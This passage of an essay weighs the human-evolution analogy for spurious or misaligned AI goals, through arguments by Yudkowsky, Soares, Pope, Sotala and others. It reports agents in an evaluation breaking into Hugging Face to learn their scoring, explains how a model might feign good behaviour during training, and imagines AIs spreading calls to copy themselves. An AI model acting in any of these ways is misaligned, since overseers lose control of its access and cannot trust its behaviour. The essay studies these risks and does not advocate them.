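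Anthropic also studied what Mythos Preview does when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". The model comments on the pattern for about seven turns. It then usually chooses a way to entertain itself, such as a story or a newsletter, and makes it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals set out to defeat a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter".

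These stories resemble the goals that people make up for games, since the model adopts an arbitrary project and organises many turns around it. It also often tries to get the user to say something else, so the story may only be a way to fill the time. The stories could come from training to write engaging replies, combined with the many serial stories in human text. A developer could have predicted that the model would try to entertain, but not that it would invent Lord Bye-ron.

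Anthropic reports that when copies of a model talk freely to each other, they sometimes invent a small task, but usually lose its structure within a few turns and then try to end the conversation or start repeating themselves. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences between its models are personalities or only trained habits of style.

### Wanting to know the score

Some agents have shown a much clearer aim. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

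This looks like the pursuit of a goal, because it led the agents to do something far outside their assigned task. The goal likely came from training that rewarded high scores, in which case a good score is a proxy for whatever the developers wanted to measure. It is close to what training rewarded, since someone who knew about the reward could have predicted an interest in how scoring works. The agents probably did not want this knowledge for its own sake. If they were certain of a perfect score, they should have had no use for it, whereas the simulated animal would keep opening boxes after a free meal.

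## What human evolution implies about spurious goals in AI

The simulated animal came to like opening boxes although only meals counted towards its fitness. People who worry about AI often point to a much larger case of the same kind, the human species. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection consistently rewarded one thing, fitness.
2. The people it produced want many other things, such as music, and hardly want fitness itself.
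3. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because it rewards results and does not write the agent's goals directly.
4. A trained AI may therefore want things that nobody asked for, and may not want what its developers did ask for.

This conclusion is only about what may happen. Some writers defend a stronger one, that a powerful AI's goals would by default differ so much from its developers' goals that the result would be disastrous. Much of the dispute is about whether human evolution supports the stronger claim.

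The argument is still taught to undergraduates. In his lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) calls humans the "famous example" of *inner misalignment*, a mismatch between what training rewarded and what the trained agent pursues. The mismatch can arise because training checks behaviour only on the training data. Suppose every dog in the training photographs is white and no cat is. A network that has learned "white means dog" gets every photograph right, and so does one that has learned what dogs look like. The two networks give different answers only on photographs unlike those in the training set, such as one of a black dog.

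Hanada explains that a model that makes plans may pursue an objective that matches the training score in every training situation but differs from it elsewhere. The human pursuit of pleasure, love and curiosity once matched the goal of leaving offspring in this way, but it no longer does.

The notes also describe a danger that human evolution does not illustrate. A model that understands training might behave well during it so that training does not change its real objective. Our distant ancestors did not know about natural selection, so they could not have tried to evade it.

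### One criterion and a thousand values

Yudkowsky's version of the argument is the best known. In his 2008 essay *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, he writes that evolution's "simple fitness criterion shattered into a thousand values". He says evolution was far too imprecise to copy that criterion into the minds it produced.

*Thou Art Godshatter* uses curiosity as one example. A creature that wanted only descendants, and knew that investigating things tends to be useful, would investigate for that reason. Humans are curious about particular kinds of problem because ancestors who inquired in that way left more descendants. People inherited a liking for this kind of inquiry, which usually persists when circumstances change, even though they could discard a belief that inquiry is useful.

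Yudkowsky has since argued that even training an AI very hard on an exact measure does not make that measure its goal. He also argues that human desires kept serving fitness fairly well until a late burst of technology, including contraception, disrupted many of the links between the two at once. An AI might similarly look well behaved until it became able to change its surroundings.

Soares separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans do not literally maximise fitness, which he hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness. This is less obvious, since people do love their children, and an AI with something close to human values might be good enough. Soares answers that the best outcome for a goal is often an extreme one, and similar goals diverge at extremes,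 so strong optimisation makes a small mismatch larger.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI divides its resources between *h*, which it spends on what people want, and *s*, which it spends on some odd thing it also likes, and that it tries to maximise

U = 100 ln(1 + *h*) + *s*

An extra unit of *h* adds about 100/(1 + *h*) to U, while an extra unit of *s* always adds 1. With up to 99 units to spend, the AI spends them all on people, and an observer would see nothing wrong. With a million units, it still spends only 99 on people and the other 999,901 on its odd liking.

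The result depends on the odd liking never wearing off. If the last term were ln(1 + *s*), the AI would spend about 99% of the million units on people. Soares's claim is therefore right for some mixtures of goals and wrong for others. Many human tastes do wear off, as when a devoted listener has had enough music for one day, but the human case is weak evidence about which kind of mixture training will produce.

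The comparison with evolution can also support a hopeful conclusion. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that people evolved a moral sense because it solved problems such as cooperating in small groups. On this view, any sufficiently intelligent social being might arrive at similar norms, so AI could develop a moral sense friendly to humans if its evolution were enough like ours. Soares anticipated this kind of argument and called it wishful thinking, though he left his reasons for another occasion. One difficulty is that human morality evolved among people who needed each other, so a similar process among AI systems might well produce systems that care about one another but not necessarily about people.

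### Whether selection ever favoured fitness

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, thinks that selection favoured different traits at different times, and never fitness as such. For example, most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see, and they spread. After the air improved, light moths became common again.

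Sotala imagines breeding such moths himself. He starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, which differ in a single gene. He lets all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, because those look light enough to him. In one generation the light version of the gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies, so it is the fitter version. It would be strange to say that the breeder was trying to increase fitness, because he was selecting for lightness, and fitness measures how strongly he did so. Sotala thinks the same description fits when birds do the selecting.

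A reader posting as leogao accepted most of these facts but not Sotala's conclusion. A breeder can choose a colour on a whim, but in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and breed, so survival and breeding are closer to what selection rewards than any colour is. AI training can also have a shifting target. When a program learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself, a new tactic wins only until the copies learn to counter it.

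Another reader went further, arguing that selection can favour the rule "grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat" through every change of climate, and that one could in principle write out fitness as an enormous list of such rules. No genome or brain could hold the list, so animals end up with something simpler that worked in the conditions they met. On this view, training an AI on human values would produce whatever simple goal happened to match those values during training. This seems the best answer to Sotala because it requires only a limit on how complicated the resulting creature can be, whether or not selection "aimed" at anything.

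Sotala also denies that people have stopped pursuing what selection favoured. In his view, they evolved to want to have sex, have children and care for them, among many other things, and to weigh these desires according to their circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden for years, have smaller families than farmers, and some used infanticide to limit family size long before modern contraception. Another reader objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since pregnancy is dangerous and exhausting. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people had no children and didn't want any.

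He adds that if people have fewer children because they were also selected to want other things, an AI trained only on human values might stay closer to its target than we did. But developers seldom reward only one thing. For example, ChatGPT's training included a reward for a nerdy style, which also led it to mention goblins.

### An old drive for art in new surroundings

Sotala and leogao then discussed art. Sotala accepts the modest claim that desires persist when their consequences change, so an AI's goals may have unintended effects in new conditions. He rejects the claim that people now behave in ways completely unrelated to what selection favoured, and that an AI's behaviour should therefore become unrecognisable. He thinks that would make sense only if something like the drive to make art were new. But people have always had such drives, and even computer games appeal to old wishes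 to pass the time, enjoy a story, meet others or feel competent.

According to leogao, nobody had claimed that the drive to make art was new. Suppose it once led people to paint on cave walls, which helped them tell each other where to find food. Today the same drive might lead someone to turn down a better-paid job and paint on canvas, which is much the same activity with different consequences.

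More abstract drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, can lead to entirely new acts because, unlike the drive to blink, they leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could rid the world of a disease. Then people eradicated smallpox, using mass-produced vaccines and international organisations. An outside observer might have mistakenly concluded that humans had suddenly acquired a new drive.

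Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood, because they hated disease too and would have cheered a story about magicians who destroyed one forever. He argued that if an AI's goals carried over into new situations in this way, we would generally be happy with the results.

Both can be right, because it is easier to recognise a goal afterwards than to predict it. The hunters of Sulawesi could probably have understood Gareth Wild's wish to complete a set, but nobody who watched them hunt would have predicted his spreadsheet of parking spaces. Sotala's optimism also relies on ancient and modern people having the same basic drives. An AI's drives would come from its training, and if they differed from ours, its new behaviour might make sense only to similar AIs.

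### Counting humans as a success

Some writers think that human evolution went well even by the standard of fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell estimates that humans have made over 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as one would expect of a typical great ape species. He defended this view in a 2023 written debate, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* His opponent pointed out that few men are eager to donate sperm, and that many people who could raise children avoid having any. Cannell answered that selection works through many variants, most of which fail, so one should judge the species rather than the individual.

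His opponent reasonably replied that humans became numerous because technology made them powerful, and power helps with almost any goal for a while. To find out what people want, one has to look at what they do once they no longer need to work at becoming powerful. Cannell grants that the comparison with a whole species would fail if a single AI suddenly took over the world, because there would be no large population in which individual oddities could cancel out.

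*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues instead that selection was good at making people care about particular aims, but that in modern conditions pursuing those aims no longer amounts to pursuing fitness. The essay scores modern people on seven aims that would have helped our ancestors to breed, including food and warmth, safety, friendship, status and parenting. The scores, which Dynomight admits to making up, average 8.2 out of 10. Yet hardly anybody tries to donate sperm or eggs to as many people as possible, which is now the most effective way to spread one's genes. (One Dutch donor may have 1,000 children.) AI developers might likewise get almost exactly the goals they reward, and then discover that they had rewarded the wrong ones.

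Dynomight warns against choosing the aims after the fact. People are very good at watching short videos on their phones, but it would be silly to count this as something selection achieved. The seven aims don't include music, pictures, stories or play. If people want these things only as a way to win friends and status, they don't need to be on the list. But if many people want them for their own sake, the list leaves out a large part of what selection, directly or indirectly, led people to care about.

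### One lifetime as the better comparison

Quintin Pope, who has written several essays against the evolution argument, objects to the premise that AI training resembles natural selection. Selection adjusted genes rather than values. Genes build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain built-in rewards, and the brain then acquires values from experience. On Pope's conservative assumption that a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes more than a billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Most AI training directly adjusts the connections that produce a model's behaviour, as experience does in a brain. Pope therefore thinks that what one person learns in a lifetime is a better guide to AI than the evolution of the species. There are also billions of people to study, whereas humans evolved only once.

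He adds that selection could never have made people value inclusive fitness. Nobody in the ancestral world had the concept, so people couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection needs such differences to work. AI developers are better placed, because a model trained on human writing learns about honesty and kindness whether or not anyone rewards those traits.

Pope also disputes the standard story behind the usual examples, which treats life on the savannah as training and modern life as the test that follows. Pope argues that ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs in different surroundings than like one system that was trained and then moved. Nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savannah, and a child learns to love ice cream by eating it.

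Comparing AI training to a human lifetime makes the likely results of training look less alien. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them. But Pope does not think people simply want whatever their brains reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as much as possible but killed a member of their family, because they have come to value the person and not just the reward. An AI might similarly come to care about things it met in training that its developers were not trying to reward.

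The imagined death metal fan shows how this could happen within one person's lifetime. Her taste for the music would have outlasted the approval that helped to form it, but it would still be recognisably connected to her experience. This fits Pope's view that learned values are not random.

One of his critics points out that fine control over a network during training does not determine how it will behave in situations outside that training, which is the black dog problem again. Another asks how an AI could learn to value doing what is right when philosophers still disagree about what that is. A third doubts that the brain has anything like the single reward number that a reinforcement-learning program receives. Without one, it is hard to say what people perfectly aligned with their own rewards would be maximising.

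Pope at first gave human lifetimes about 60% of the weight in his thinking on this question, evolution about 4%, and other sources the rest. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI itself, which seems sensible now that researchers can look for odd goals in real models. Evolution is still a close match for one kind of experiment, Singh and colleagues' search for reward functions, in which an outer process chose the rewards and each new learner started from nothing.

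### Bear fat with honey and salt

Developers might be able to predict any unintended goals that training produces. To argue that this is hard, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who expects people to want bear fat with honey and salt and does not think of ice cream. The bear fat dish apparently began as an objection to him. According to a reader on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky used to describe ice cream as a mixture of sugar, fat and salt beyond anything our ancestors could get. The reader replied that our ancestors had honey, animal fat and salt.

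For *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, Liu (2025) bought a jar of rendered bear fat from a company in Vermont and served it with honey and flakes of salt at a writers' residency. About ten people came to taste it, and six filled in a survey. They gave both the bear fat and ice cream an average of 8.5 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks.

The six tasters were not a fair sample because they had volunteered to eat bear fat, and they were comparing a new food with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky joked that some of his followers were determined to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody was getting rich selling bear fat if it was so delicious. Others answered that bears are hard to farm. One person proposed setting up two free stalls in public to see which drew the longer queue. A blind tasting would be better, because the queues would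 also depend on how much strangers trust bear fat.

Still, the experiment separates two predictions that the example had combined. The alien may have been right about what people would enjoy and wrong only about what they would manufacture. One reader noted that this matters because the worry about AI concerns what a system will do when few practical limits remain. If the difficulty of farming bears is all that keeps bear fat out of the shops, people with fewer limits would eat more of it, and the alien's forecast would become more accurate as people grew more powerful.

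This weakens the example more than the argument. Tastes in food are easy to predict because the things people like to eat still contain, or imitate, what they evolved to seek. The taste for distorted guitars would have been much harder to predict.

A rough forecast of goals is sometimes enough. A host who knows that the guests like sweet, fatty food can feed them well without foreseeing ice cream. But a developer who knows only that a model's goal will be something like approval cannot tell whether it will do honest work or flatter its users.

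### What each account of art would mean for AI

The rival explanations of art suggest different places to look for unintended goals, provided that training resembles the process each of them describes.

If Pinker is right that music is a by-product, some of an AI's goals might also come from useful abilities and rewards combining in ways that nobody rewarded. Developers who checked only their own reward rules would miss these goals. Kim and colleagues' network gained only an ability to pick out music, but in an agent that makes choices, the same kind of accident could produce a preference. Developers could look for one by examining the model's internal workings, or by letting it act freely and observing what it does, as Anthropic did with pairs of Claude models.

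If people evolved to enjoy music because it bonded groups or advertised their strength, the likely spurious goals in AI are proxies, which are easier to anticipate. A developer could list everything that regularly accompanied high scores during training and treat each item as a possible goal. An interest in how the scoring works would be near the top of the list. Proxies cause the most trouble when someone finds an easy way to get them without the thing they used to accompany, as the makers of sucralose did by providing sweetness without the calories.

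Runaway courtship displays are hard to predict, even though selection produced them, because they depend on small chance differences at the start. Something similar might happen if one AI system graded another's work and each learned from the other. The qualities they both favored could drift far from what the developers intended while the scores kept rising.

Cultural transmission would mean that some goals form *after* training. As in the singing experiments, passing things on can strengthen whatever the participants have in common. Copies of one AI model have much in common, so conversation between them could magnify a leaning too slight to notice when testing a single copy. Dynomight worries that if AI systems talked to each other on forums, a message urging them to copy themselves to more servers might spread further than one urging them to please their owners, whatever goal their developers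 had chosen. This danger requires systems that retain what they pick up, either in a memory or through later training on each other's writing, because a model that starts every conversation afresh loses any leaning it picked up in the last one.

Developers want an AI assistant to take up whatever goal a user gives it, much as people can invent a game and decide to care about parking spaces. The same flexibility might allow a system to take up aims that nobody gave it. No list made in advance would cover them all, so it would be more useful to know how readily the system drops a goal. Wild's goal stayed subordinate to his other concerns, whereas Saint Simeon's took over his life. Developers could test this by giving an AI an absorbing task, making the task pointless halfway through or bringing it into conflict with something more important, and seeing whether the AI stops.

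### Spurious from whose point of view

People who call music a spurious goal are comparing it with what selection rewarded. From the listener's point of view, nothing has gone wrong. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky welcomes the thousand desires that evolution gave people and asks whether they ought instead to fill the galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. He answers "So what?" to the point that evolution also produced the tastes by which he judges this.

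*The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* explains why this approval is unsurprising. People judge the outcome of evolution by standards that evolved along with them, so they naturally think it turned out well. In the essay's dialogue, one speaker marvels that a process as cruel as evolution could produce creatures that love beauty. The other replies that this looks like a marvellous coincidence only to someone who already values beauty.

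Our satisfaction with music is not a reason to expect that AI will develop goals we like. A hopeful writer in the debate over Pope's ideas observed that inner misalignment is the only process known to have produced human values. A critic replied that a gun that has fired one bullet can fire another, but nobody should expect the second bullet to hit the first. Training on human writing may make human values a more likely result, because it provides examples of those values, which evolution didn't have. We need experiments on AI models to find out how much it helps.

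An AI with a spurious goal might endorse it as warmly as people endorse music. Telling the AI that the goal was an accident of training might then have no more effect than telling a cellist that playing doesn't help her pass on her genes. Soares imagines that a powerful AI might view the confused wishes of the people who trained it much as people view evolution. People see that evolution isn't coherent enough to want anything, and they wouldn't obey it if it were.

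Natural selection has no interests, so it lost nothing when people took up the cello, but developers and users do have interests. Whether they should mind an AI's spurious goal depends on what else the AI wants and how much the goal takes from them. An assistant that fully shared its users' aims and also loved serial stories would be like the opera lover who still wants descendants above everything else. Developers and users have more reason to object to the AI that spends 99 units of its budget on people and 999,901 on its odd liking, although with a smaller budget nobody could have told the two AIs apart.
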